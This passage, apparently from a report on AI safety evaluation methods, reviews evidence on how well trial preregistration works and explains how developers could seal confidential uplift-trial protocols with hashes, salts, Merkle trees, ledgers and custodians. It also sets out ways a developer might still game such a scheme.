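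Most of these audits also came too late to affect the decisions that relied on the trials. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* found that researchers comparing protocols with publications had usually waited four to eight years after approval. That delay may be tolerable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. The FDA's practice is a better guide for uplift trials than these audits, because its reviewers compared the plan with the data while they could still withhold approval.

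## How public and private preregistrations have worked in practice

The FDA's reviewers could check drug trials against their plans because companies had to send them the plans. A public registry lets anyone make a similar check. Researchers have used registries to study how often teams follow their registered plans, and whether registering a plan changes the results even if nobody reads it. Both questions matter for confidential plans, which would have very few readers.

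### Changed outcomes in five medical journals

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the article for them, a second checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the work. They counted any declared change to the planned outcomes as correct reporting.

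Across the 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without saying that these were new. Fifty-eight trials (87 per cent) had some discrepancy. That figure includes secondary outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the 62 per cent in the Danish files, which covered only primary outcomes.

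Goldacre and colleagues wrote a correction letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
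| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and that they had found no discrepancy that would change how a trial should be interpreted.

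The *Annals* editors had a point, since COMPare's coding gave a missing secondary outcome at one time point the same weight as any other discrepancy. The *New England Journal* had a nearly perfect record on primary outcomes, even though COMPare judged that 20 of its 22 trials needed a letter. But readers can't judge whether a change was harmless unless they know it was made. Editors can also get the details wrong. The *New England Journal* insisted that its article on a hepatitis C treatment trial included a result for four weeks after treatment, but the result it pointed to came from the fourth week of treatment.

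Uplift trials are few, so a day's work on each is manageable. Correcting reviewers' mistakes would be harder. Goldacre and colleagues posted all their coding sheets online, and feedback exposed two errors among 756 discrepancies. Outsiders could not correct reviews of a confidential plan this way, so a second reviewer should repeat the comparison independently.

Twenty teams of trial authors replied to the published letters. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed the replies in a companion paper, also called *COMPare* (2019). Some teams defended their outcomes by citing protocols that the public couldn't see. One team cited a protocol it had sent to *The Lancet* shortly after its trial began, which listed outcomes missing from the published version. For another trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period in two registries and a protocol.

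A dated deposit would help settle such disputes, but only if it is clear which version governs the trial. An uplift team might register a short public plan and deposit the full one confidentially. If the two named different primary endpoints, the team could later cite whichever suited it, so someone should check that the plans match before the trial starts.

Researchers who ran a blood pressure trial argued that they had fixed their endpoints before unblinding. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial starts. Active Site also wrote its analysis plan after its trial had begun, but it disclosed this and described its changes, which is all that this rule requires.

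### Undisclosed deviations in psychology

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, studied every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors earned the badge by declaring that they had posted a plan in a permanent public place, and nobody reviewed the plans. The 23 articles had 38 plans. Claesen and colleagues had to set aside 11. For four, they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or couldn't find it where the authors said it was. The other seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

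For the remaining 27 studies, two raters compared the plan with the article on six points: hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusions, procedure and analysis. Only two studies followed the plan on all six, and one more disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies), where a small change can move a p-value across 0.05. Fourteen studies included analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of them disclosed all of these.

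Some deviations were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. Claesen and colleagues counted all deviations alike and did not estimate whether any had changed a result. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a team with a less specific plan could appear to have followed it more closely.

Claesen and colleagues then sent their coding to the articles' authors and changed 14 of 162 judgements based on the replies. They had misread the stopping rule in three studies. Some authors explained that journal reviewers had suggested the changes to their plans. Others had left out steps they considered routine, such as removing duplicate internet addresses.

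These were among the first preregistered studies in psychology, and later evidence on whether practice has improved is mixed. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies from 2017 to 2020, which found undisclosed deviations in 65 per cent of them but better adherence over time. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, a larger study, scored 300 plans for detail. It also found frequent undisclosed deviations, but no improvement over time.

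Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, disputes part of the larger study. He helped design AsPredicted, the registry Active Site used. AsPredicted plans had scored worse than those on the Open Science Framework (OSF), another popular registry, but about 85 per cent of the OSF plans came from a contest whose organisers had already screened them for detail, which biased the comparison in the OSF's favour. Simonsohn also thinks the scoring was too strict. The lowest-scoring AsPredicted plan, with 8 out of 100, still gave the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the two conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 participants. A reader could use that plan to detect a switched endpoint but not a convenient exclusion, because it had no exclusion rules. His objections largely do not affect the finding about undisclosed deviations.

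### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration might still do some good by making researchers commit themselves, even if teams often depart from public plans and few people notice. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) has the most striking figures in support of this. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the NHLBI, the American government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. The researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

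Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their teams had been free to choose an outcome after seeing the data, between 12 and 14 (48 to 56 per cent) could have announced a success, which is close to the earlier period's success rate of 57 per cent. This fits the idea that the earlier teams chose their outcomes that way. But Kaplan and Irvin did not compare the earlier articles with their original protocols, so they can't show that this happened.

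Registration also began exactly when the later period did, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The institute became directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care also improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparison groups in the later trials as an explanation, because about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they say they can't establish cause.

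### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Economists can compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals from 2018 to 2021. For 83 of the articles, the trial had been registered before it ended. Of these, 44 had a detailed analysis plan attached to the registration, and the other 39 had only the registry's completed short form.

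Brodeur and colleagues relied partly on a caliper test, which counts the results just above and just below the significance threshold. By chance, results should be spread smoothly across that narrow range. An excess of results just above the threshold suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance, or that journals preferred significant results.

Registration alone made almost no difference. Within the band, results from registered trials were about two percentage points less likely to be significant than results from unregistered ones, a gap well within chance. Among registered trials, however, those with an analysis plan had about ten points fewer significant results in the band than those without. The team also estimated how much likelier a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

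| Trials | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 times |
| Registered, all | 1.65 times |
| Registered without an analysis plan | 2.09 times |
| Registered with an analysis plan | 1.38 times |

Short registrations leave a team a lot of freedom. Some listed an outcome as vague as "health outcomes", and about a third of the results in registered articles were for outcomes the registration did not mention.

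Researchers chose whether to write a detailed plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to do so, so the ten-point gap does not show that plans stop p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues also found that trials with a plan did not do significantly better on the caliper test than unregistered trials. The gap may therefore reflect the teams that registered without a plan as much as the plans themselves. It also appeared only around the 5 per cent threshold, not the 10 per cent one.

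Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their own study, but it did not include the comparison of trials with and without analysis plans. They also can't prove that they posted the plan before running any analysis, so they call the study exploratory.

Both studies test for an excess of significant results, but a developer that hopes for no uplift would prefer nonsignificant ones. An equivalent test for uplift trials would need to detect an excess of results just short of a threshold, and there are far too few trials for that.

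Neither study recorded whether anyone read the plans. The economics registry does not vet the plans that researchers attach, so any benefit must come from the discipline of writing one or from the thought that somebody might check it later. Sealing the plan would not remove the benefit of writing it. *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a PLOS Blogs post by Hilda Bastian, describes a 2024 workshop where the psychologist E.J. Wagenmakers said that writing down his expectations helps him notice when he was wrong. But a developer that already knows what result it wants has less use for such a reminder, and a sealed plan constrains it only if it expects someone to open the plan.

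### A paper on replication that critics checked

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show what preregistration could achieve. It reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories that used large samples and preregistered tests. Attempts to repeat the findings succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half in earlier projects of this kind. UC Santa Barbara, home to one of the laboratories, presented the six-year project as evidence that best practice makes findings replicable. The team of prominent reformers behind the paper included Brian Nosek, a leading advocate of preregistration, and Leif Nelson, who writes a blog on research methods with Simonsohn.

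The team wrote that "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered", both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer read the project's plan in the registry. Collins recounts in a blog post on preregistration that they found detailed descriptions of other calculations but no mention of testing the paper's main claim, that rigorous methods improve replication. The plan also did not define the measure of replication that the claim rested on. Replication can reasonably be measured in several ways, so without a definition in the plan, readers couldn't know whether the team had chosen its measure before seeing the results.

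*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a statistics blog post, reports that the investigation took more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), states that the main claim was not preregistered, although the article had said it was. It also lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", misstated hypotheses and incomplete reporting.

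The journal's reviewers could also have read the plan, but they apparently missed the problem. Two outsiders caught it because they doubted the claim and could check the plan without permission. If the plan had been confidential, they could have criticised the choice of measure but not shown that the plan omitted it. The authors could also have cited a genuine dated receipt to support a false statement.

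An authorised reviewer could have made the same discovery, given the right files and instructions. The project had a plan for each study and one for the whole project. A reviewer who received only the study plans might have found that every experiment matched its plan and approved the paper. A safer review would start from the report, list each claim in its abstract, and look for the passage in the plan that supports it. For an uplift trial, the list would include any sentence about risk that the developer intends to use in its release decision.

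Critics who volunteer tend to have a reason for doubt, and a developer choosing its own reviewers has little reason to invite them. Letting outsiders submit questions, such as "Did the plan define the pass mark?", could partly make up for their absence. The reviewers would answer these questions without releasing the plan.

### Studies that never reach the public

The OSF makes private registrations public after four years, which allowed Ensinck and Lakens (2023) to measure how many registered studies go unshared in *An Inception Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies are Published*. They sampled 315 registrations from before November 2017, of which 169 were for actual research studies. Researchers had shared the results of 104 of these (62 per cent) in some public form. In the journal version, *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*,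 they estimate that 5,316 of the 9,172 studies on the registry had been shared, leaving about 3,900 unshared.

Researchers who explained why they had not shared a study most often gave practical reasons, such as a lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and rejection by journals. An unshared study is therefore weak evidence that someone buried a result. It can also be hard to tell whether a study is missing. Ensinck and Lakens learned of publications that their search had missed only after emailing researchers.

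In the sample for *An Inception Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies*, researchers had opened about half of the registrations themselves, and the OSF had opened the rest automatically. The paper concludes that automatic opening substantially increases the number of studies other scientists can learn about. The size of that increase depends on how accurately the two groups were sorted. The study's method assumed that researchers had opened a registration themselves if a related project page was public. In a signed PREreview of the manuscript, van den Akker urged checking this method with the registry's operators.

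Outsiders can't count the unreleased plans on AsPredicted, because each plan stays private until its authors release it. The site's operators could publish that count without revealing the plans' contents.

Public registry entries don't always show what happened to a study. Collins found that researchers using the American Economic Association's registry had marked as completed only about half of the trials due to end between 2014 and 2019. The others may have finished, failed or never begun.

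### Does preregistration need an audience?

Simonsohn's account of what preregistration is for also supports keeping plans private. He regards a plan as an appendix to a paper, which helps readers tell planned tests from unplanned ones and is useful only if they read it alongside that paper. On this view, researchers need to release the plan when they publish. If a study never produces a paper, little is lost by keeping its plan private, since there is no reported analysis to check.

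Privacy may also persuade more researchers to register. The Center for Open Science (COS), which runs the OSF, held a contest with prizes for preregistered studies. According to COS's *Looking Back on the Prereg Challenge and Forward To More Credible Research* (2019), some researchers feared that competitors would steal their ideas, and COS responded partly by making its option to keep a plan private for a time more prominent. A developer with an unreleased model has a similar worry and more money at stake.

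The argument for public registration is that it can reveal studies that never produced a paper. Bastian reports that Isabelle Boutron, another speaker at the workshop, credited public trial registers with "collective accountability", because regulators and researchers can see which planned trials never reported. Bastian adds that this works in medicine because almost everyone registers. Where few do, a register can't show how many studies went unreported. By that reasoning, even a fully public register of uplift trials would offer little at first unless developers had to use it.

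A team can also file several private plans and reveal only the one that suits its result. If a model gives no uplift and a team files three plans for its trial, each naming a different, independent endpoint, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one endpoint will show a false positive. AsPredicted has a partial defence: according to Simonsohn, its software flags plans that are too similar and links plans for similar studies filed within days of one another. A team could avoid this by filing its second plan elsewhere.

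Simonsohn is mainly worried about p-hacking in published papers, while Boutron is mainly worried about trials that the public never learns about. A developer could address much of Boutron's concern by publishing the existence, date and expected end of each trial while keeping the protocol confidential, but addressing Simonsohn's requires someone to read the protocol.

Making a plan public doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Bastian reports that most systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, don't include a search of the trial registers. In anaesthesiology, only 12 per cent did. A closed plan with one appointed reader could receive more scrutiny than a public plan that nobody reads.

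COS staff reviewed over 3,000 plans for its contest before the studies began, which shows that such review is possible on a large scale. Most applicants had to revise their plan only once before COS approved it. COS had intended to use outside reviewers but relied on its own employees because of legal advice about users' privacy. The reviews made the plans more complete but did not ensure that researchers followed them, and in 2019 COS still listed adherence to plans and the disclosure of changes among the problems to solve. Reviewers of an uplift trial would therefore have to read the plan before the first participant starts and later compare it with the finished report.

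## Sealing a protocol with cryptographic commitments

Reviewers of a confidential plan need to know that the file they are reading is the one the team wrote before the trial. French scientists have long had a paper solution, a sealed letter (*pli cacheté*) deposited at the Academy of Sciences in Paris. The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) gives the purpose as dating a discovery without publishing it. The secretariat writes the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on the author's receipt. Pour la Science (2013) counts more than 18,000 such letters between 1735 and 2012.

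Authors have asked the Academy to open only a small fraction of their sealed letters. René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, deposited letters before publishing four of his 14 notes on "N-rays", a new kind of radiation he announced in 1903. The rays turned out not to exist. Nobody else wanted credit for discovering them, so Blondlot never asked the Academy to open his letters. The Academy may open any letter after 100 years, but until then a letter that no longer helps its author usually stays sealed.

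### A code in place of an envelope

A commitment replaces the envelope with a short code that the team can publish. The team computes the code with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Even a tiny change to the file produces a very different code. For example, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

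A commitment is hiding if nobody can work out the content from the code, and binding if the author can't produce a second document with the same code. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) gives the number of attempts needed to break each property by trial and error. With a code of n bits, finding a document that fits a given code takes about 2ⁿ attempts, but finding any two documents that share a code takes only about 2^(n/2). The lower number applies to binding, because a dishonest author can write both documents before publishing the code. For SHA-256 it is 2¹²⁸, which would take a billion computers, each making a billion attempts a second, about ten trillion years.

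Shortening a hash makes it much weaker. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on how language models handle conflicting information, describes hashing the system, data, scoring program and hypotheses before each test. It prints only the first 16 characters (64 bits) of each hash. An author could find two files that share those 16 characters in about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in a day. Nothing suggests that anyone did so here, but a team that wants to bind itself should publish all 64 characters.

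Hash functions can also become less secure over time. Philippe and colleagues cite SHA-1, an older function for which researchers eventually made two different PDF files with the same code. They suggest combining two functions so that the commitment stays binding as long as one of them is sound. If a function comes into doubt, the author can seal the same document again with a newer function.

### From the final document to the opening

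The imaginary developer from earlier sections could seal its protocol like this:

1. It finishes the protocol and saves it as a single file. From then on it keeps that exact file, because even re-saving it in a word processor may change hidden formatting and so change the code.
2. It generates a salt, which is a long random number, and attaches it to the front of the file.
3. It hashes the salt and the file together and stores both securely.
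4. It sends the code to an independent service that records when it arrived. The developer can then publish the code and the date.
5. To open the plan, it gives a reviewer the file and the salt. The reviewer hashes them and checks that the result matches the published code.

The timestamp in step 4 proves that the plan existed by the recorded date. Someone other than the researchers has to provide it, because a code that first appears in the finished report shows only that the file hasn't changed since the report came out.

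Philippe and colleagues add a way to prove that a document was sealed after a given time. The other side supplies a fresh random number, which the author includes in the document before hashing it. NIST's Randomness Beacon, which Active Site used for its random draw, could supply this number. If each trial had its own number, a developer couldn't present a plan it had sealed for an earlier model as the plan for the current one.

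### Why the salt matters

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says in its glossary that nobody can reverse-engineer a message from its hash, which is true only if the message is hard to guess. Suppose the developer seals one line of a standard form, giving the uplift at which it will tighten its safeguards. The line allows any value from 0.0 to 99.9 percentage points, so it has 1,000 possible values. A competitor can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the published hash.

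With a random 256-bit salt, the competitor would have to try every threshold with every possible salt, which is infeasible. The salt must stay secret until the opening. It must also be truly random, because a salt made from the company's name and the date adds very little protection.

The salt's length should also be fixed in advance, or the author could later move the boundary between salt and text. For example, a salt ending in "1" followed by the text "0 points" forms the same string as the same salt without its final "1" followed by "10 points". Both versions therefore have the same code, so the author could claim either threshold.

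Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose using salts to seal another kind of short answer, the score a language model gives when it grades another model's output. The grader would hash its score with a secret salt and post the code to a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. It would receive the identity of the model it had graded only after posting the code, and would then reveal the score and the salt so that others could check them against the code. Experts marking an uplift trial could seal their marks the same way before anyone unblinds the arms. The code would prove that a mark hadn't changed since it was sealed, but not that the expert hadn't already guessed the participant's arm.

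### Opening one part of a plan

With a single hash, the team has to show a reader either the whole protocol or nothing. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the team open one part at a time. The developer splits its protocol into eight parts:

1. participants and exclusions
2. the model and its safeguards
3. the primary endpoint
4. other endpoints
5. sample size and stopping rule
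6. statistical tests and thresholds
7. task instructions
8. the marking scheme

The developer gives each of the eight parts its own salt and hashes the part and salt together, which produces eight codes, H1 to H8. It then hashes neighbouring codes together in pairs, so H1 and H2 produce H12. Repeating this step reduces the eight codes to four, then two, then one. The developer publishes only the last one, called the root.

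After the trial, the developer wants to prove that the pass rate was its primary endpoint without revealing the dangerous task instructions in part 7. It releases part 3, the salt for part 3, and the sibling hashes H4, H12 and H5678. A reader can use these to recompute the root hash and check that it matches the one the developer committed to.

| The reader hashes | The result is |
|---|---|
| Salt 3 and part 3 | H3 |
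| H3 and H4 | H34 |
| H12 and H34 | H1234 |
| H1234 and H5678 | The root, if part 3 is genuine |

If the last result matches the published root, part 3 was in the sealed protocol. The reader learns nothing useful about the other seven parts. The check requires three sibling hashes for a protocol with eight parts and only ten for one with 1,024.

Each part needs its own salt. The proof for part 3 includes H4, so if all eight parts shared a salt, a reader who received that salt with part 3 could guess the contents of part 4 and check each guess against H4.

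The developer can still mislead readers by opening only part of the protocol. For example, it might name the pass rate as the primary endpoint in part 3 and the average score in part 6, then open whichever part suits the result. A fixed public template reduces this risk by reserving part 3 for the primary endpoint, and readers can tell from the order of the hashes whether the opened text came from that position. But a clause in part 6 could still make the average score primary if few students pass, and only someone who reads the whole protocol can rule that out.

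### An escrow designed for North Korea

Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme for a harder negotiation, over North Korea's nuclear disarmament. The United States wanted a complete list of the country's nuclear sites before disarmament began, but the American military could also use such a list to choose targets. Under their proposal, North Korea would seal the whole list at the start, publish the root, and open one site at a time as talks and inspections progressed.

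The tree has an entry for every point on a map grid. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, the grid has 151,200 points, while researchers expect only 100 to 200 sites. For every point where it declares no site, North Korea seals a statement that nothing is there. If American officials later suspect an undeclared site, they give its coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. The entry contains either a declaration made at the outset or a denial that inspectors can check on the ground.

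Each entry can also have layers. The outer layer might give a site's location and type, along with the hash of an inner layer that lists the warheads stored there. An uplift team could similarly reveal the number and length of its tasks while keeping the instructions sealed in an inner layer.

Empty entries could also help deal with missing trials. A developer could seal a form with one entry for each combination of model and type of task, and write "no trial" wherever it had run none. If a former employee then described an unreported virology trial, a regulator could ask the developer to open the entry for that model and task. If the entry said "no trial" and the trial had taken place, the regulator would have a dated record of the developer's lie. This works less well for uplift trials than for missile sites, because satellites can observe a missile base, while a trial with 40 people using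 laptops in a rented office would go unnoticed. The regulator would also need the power to demand payroll or recruitment records.

### A retracted method for timestamping trials

Irving and Holden (2016), in *How blockchain-timestamped protocols could improve the trustworthiness of medical science*, tried to seal a medical protocol using Bitcoin. They hashed the registered plan of a trial that had already been reported, and meant to use the hash as the private key to a Bitcoin account. Software derives an account's public address from its private key, so a small payment to that address would prove that the plan existed by the payment date. They reported that the transaction took under five minutes and cost nothing, and that a second researcher had reproduced the address from the document.

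The idea came from a 2014 blog post by Benjamin Carlisle, a doctoral student in biomedical ethics. The first version of Irving and Holden's paper did not credit him, and Retraction Watch's *Plagiarism concerns raised over popular blockchain paper on catching misconduct* (2016) noted passages that closely matched his post.

The method had also failed. Himmelstein explained in *The most interesting case of scientific irreproducibility?* that Irving and Holden had entered the hash as the password to an online Bitcoin wallet, which generated its private key at random. He opened two accounts with the same password and got two different addresses. The blockchain record therefore did not depend on the protocol, and the payment proved nothing about it. Irving and Holden had also hashed text from a Word document, and copying formatted text into a plain text box can change line breaks and tables, which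 changes the hash.

The journal's first two reviewers had approved the paper without examining the cryptography. A later reviewer reached the same conclusion as Himmelstein, and the authors retracted the paper in 2017.

A team can catch this kind of mistake by testing the seal right after making it. Someone outside the team takes the file and the salt, computes the code on a different machine with standard software, and compares the result with the public record. In the third version of their paper, Irving and Holden said they had verified the timestamp by logging back into the original account. That test couldn't help, because readers must be able to check the date without the author's password.

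Himmelstein also pointed out that even a working timestamp can't prove who wrote a document, or that the author didn't timestamp other versions. Irving and Holden had conceded that someone could prepare several protocols, but thought this would take a lot of planning and leave a permanent public trail. However, preparing another version might only require changing one line and saving the file again. The trail wouldn't help much, because a hash carries no name and nobody could connect it to the trial. Some newer services combine many hashes into one blockchain entry, so an outsider couldn't count them.

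### Sealed plans in recent AI studies

AI researchers have begun to use the same tools in their own experiments. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports three studies of Claude Opus 5. For two of them, the researchers sealed their random seeds before contacting the model and revealed them afterwards, so a checker could rebuild every planned run. They warn that readers can use hashes to identify the evidence and confirm that it is complete, but not to learn how the model behaved.

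A team can also depart from a plan whose date is well established. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of 60 trained AI systems, deposited its protocol and had an outside archive, Software Heritage, take snapshots of it. Under the plan, nobody would evaluate the results until all 60 systems had finished training. The team's software instead evaluated each system as it finished, so the researchers had seen outcomes before they corrected an error in a denominator and reached their verdict. They disclosed this and reported that they had not changed the scientific plan in response to the results. The snapshots could not have revealed the early look, and some logs that might have helped a later checker were missing. An uplift team that promises to keep scores from its analysts needs access records as well as a sealed plan.

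Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) went further in *Double Blind Evals*, running a test in which the evaluators kept their questions secret from Google and Google kept its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret from them. Both loaded their material into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, and each side checks the hash before sending anything. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered hazards including chemical and biological weapons.

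The test still required trust in Google. Some of the code was proprietary, and the evaluators accepted that they could not inspect everything that ran. Google's services signed and checked the hash, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the hash. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

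An uplift team could adapt the method by sealing its analysis program before the trial, then loading the participants' results into an enclave that ran the program and released only the uplift estimate and its interval. Readers would know that the planned analysis had produced the number, even if they never saw the tasks. But the enclave would analyse whatever results it received, so it couldn't detect that an expert had marked one arm harshly or that the team had left out five participants.

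Readers would also need somewhere to find the codes. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that gathers more than 100,000 published test results for AI models. The platform leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems, so readers would have to look there for a sealed plan.

### Twenty plans, one opened

The developer could seal 20 plans for the same trial, each naming a different primary endpoint, then open only the one whose result it prefers and not disclose the other 19. The opened plan would have a genuine timestamp and match the report. If the model doesn't help, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent with 20 plans, up from 14 per cent with three. If the model does help, at least one of 20 independent endpoints, each with 60 per cent power, is almost certain to miss the effect.

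Besides publishing the code, it can help to keep a public ledger that numbers every deposit consecutively and shows the depositor, trial and date. A custodian who has agreed in advance when to open it can also hold a full copy of the protocol, including the salts.

| What the team does | With a complete numbered ledger | With a custodian's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Seals 20 plans and opens one | Cured: readers can count the other 19 | Not cured if the team leaves the others elsewhere |
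| Refuses to open its plan | Exposed, but the plan stays shut | Cured, if the team can't withdraw its consent |
| Loses the file or the salt | Exposed, but the plan is gone | Cured |
| Seals a vague plan | Not cured | Not cured |
| Runs a trial without sealing a plan | Not cured | Not cured |

The ledger works only if readers reject any plan that isn't on it. Otherwise the developer can timestamp spare plans elsewhere and produce one when needed. Each entry must also identify its trial, so that readers can tell 20 plans for one trial from single plans for 20 trials, and each amendment must identify the plan it changes. Each new entry can include the hash of the one before, so that anyone who has saved a later hash can detect whether the ledger's keeper has deleted an earlier entry.

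The French Academy's register already has some of these features. It numbers each letter, records withdrawals, and allows each author only two deposits a year. Ten colleagues could still deposit 20 plans a year between them, so a ledger for uplift trials should limit deposits per trial rather than per author. Even a team's own list can help. *Don't Pick a Winner* includes its first sealed test in its table, although it no longer uses the results as evidence because the scoring rule proved too lenient.

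In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present a procedure for checking claims that an AI agent has made a discovery. The team registers its plan before the run, and every audit it starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if the audit fails or never finishes. An independent authority would hold the records so that any audit started but left out could be detected. Ning and colleagues tested the calculations on audits they had run themselves and issued no formal certificates, so the independent authority's role remains untested.

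In the 20-plan example, a total allowance of 5 per cent would leave 0.25 per cent for each plan. Strict corrections like this make uplift harder to detect, which would suit a developer hoping for a null result. Such a developer's allowance should instead limit how often it may wrongly claim to have ruled out uplift.

If a developer says that a disk failed and the salt is gone, outsiders can't tell from the published code whether that is true or the developer is refusing to open the plan. Leaving a copy with a custodian removes this excuse, provided the custodian hashes the file on arrival and confirms that it matches the published code. If the file is encrypted, the custodian also needs the key. The agreement with the custodian also has to bar withdrawals. The French Academy lets an author take back a letter unopened, which leaves only a date in the register.

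Neither measure can detect trials that never had a plan, unless someone can compare the ledger with outside evidence, such as ethics approvals. A plan sealed after the data came in will also have a valid timestamp. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers may be tempted to do this when they can rerun an experiment cheaply. Its template has them attest that data collection hasn't begun, though it admits that this guarantees nothing. An uplift trial is harder to rerun because it needs new participants, whose dated consent forms and payment records a reviewer can compare with the timestamp.

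No kind of seal makes a vague plan more precise, because a hash only shows whether the text has changed. A custodian could reject any plan that doesn't name a measure, a test and a threshold, but someone qualified to spot omissions would have to read the plan before the trial starts.

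## Who could hold a confidential protocol, and who could check it

As of late 2026, nobody appears to run a standing service that holds the confidential plans of uplift trials and has qualified people read them. Some developers may have private arrangements with a government institute or an auditor, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar gap in AI auditing generally. Researchers agree that secure facilities would let outsiders examine models and companies more closely with little loss of security, but existing facilities lag behind what is possible. The nearest proposals deal with other problems. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a RAND paper, suggests tamper-evident records for AI tools that design biological sequences, so that a DNA synthesis company could check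 where a sequence came from.

A scheme for uplift trials would therefore have to build on existing organisations. The custodian has to be independent of the developer and able to store dangerous material. The scheme also needs someone with enough expertise to notice a vague protocol, someone with the power to make developers deposit their protocols, and someone with a duty to compare each protocol with the study's report. Different bodies can fill these roles.

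### Registries with private modes

Until 2015, researchers could keep a registration on the OSF private forever. That May, the OSF's operator, COS, announced that every new registration would become public within a year. Fitneva (2015), in *Re: Important Update to Registrations on OSF*, asked for four years instead, because developmental psychologists can rarely finish a study in one year when too many of them recruit from the same pool of children. Christopher Chambers, a neuroscientist who joined the discussion, was planning an online trial with about 50,000 people and didn't want them to read its hypotheses while it was running.

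Brian Nosek of COS gave two reasons for ending permanent privacy: people would use unlimited private storage as a free archive for anything, and a registry is supposed to bring research to light. COS settled on a maximum of four years, which is still the limit given on the OSF help page *Submit Your Draft Registration*. Researchers can make a plan public sooner, but according to *End an Embargo Early (Registrations)*, every administrator of the registration has to approve, and nobody can make it private again.

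Four years is probably long enough to protect an unreleased model, but not a dangerous procedure. A team could register only a commitment, but it would then have to store the document somewhere else.

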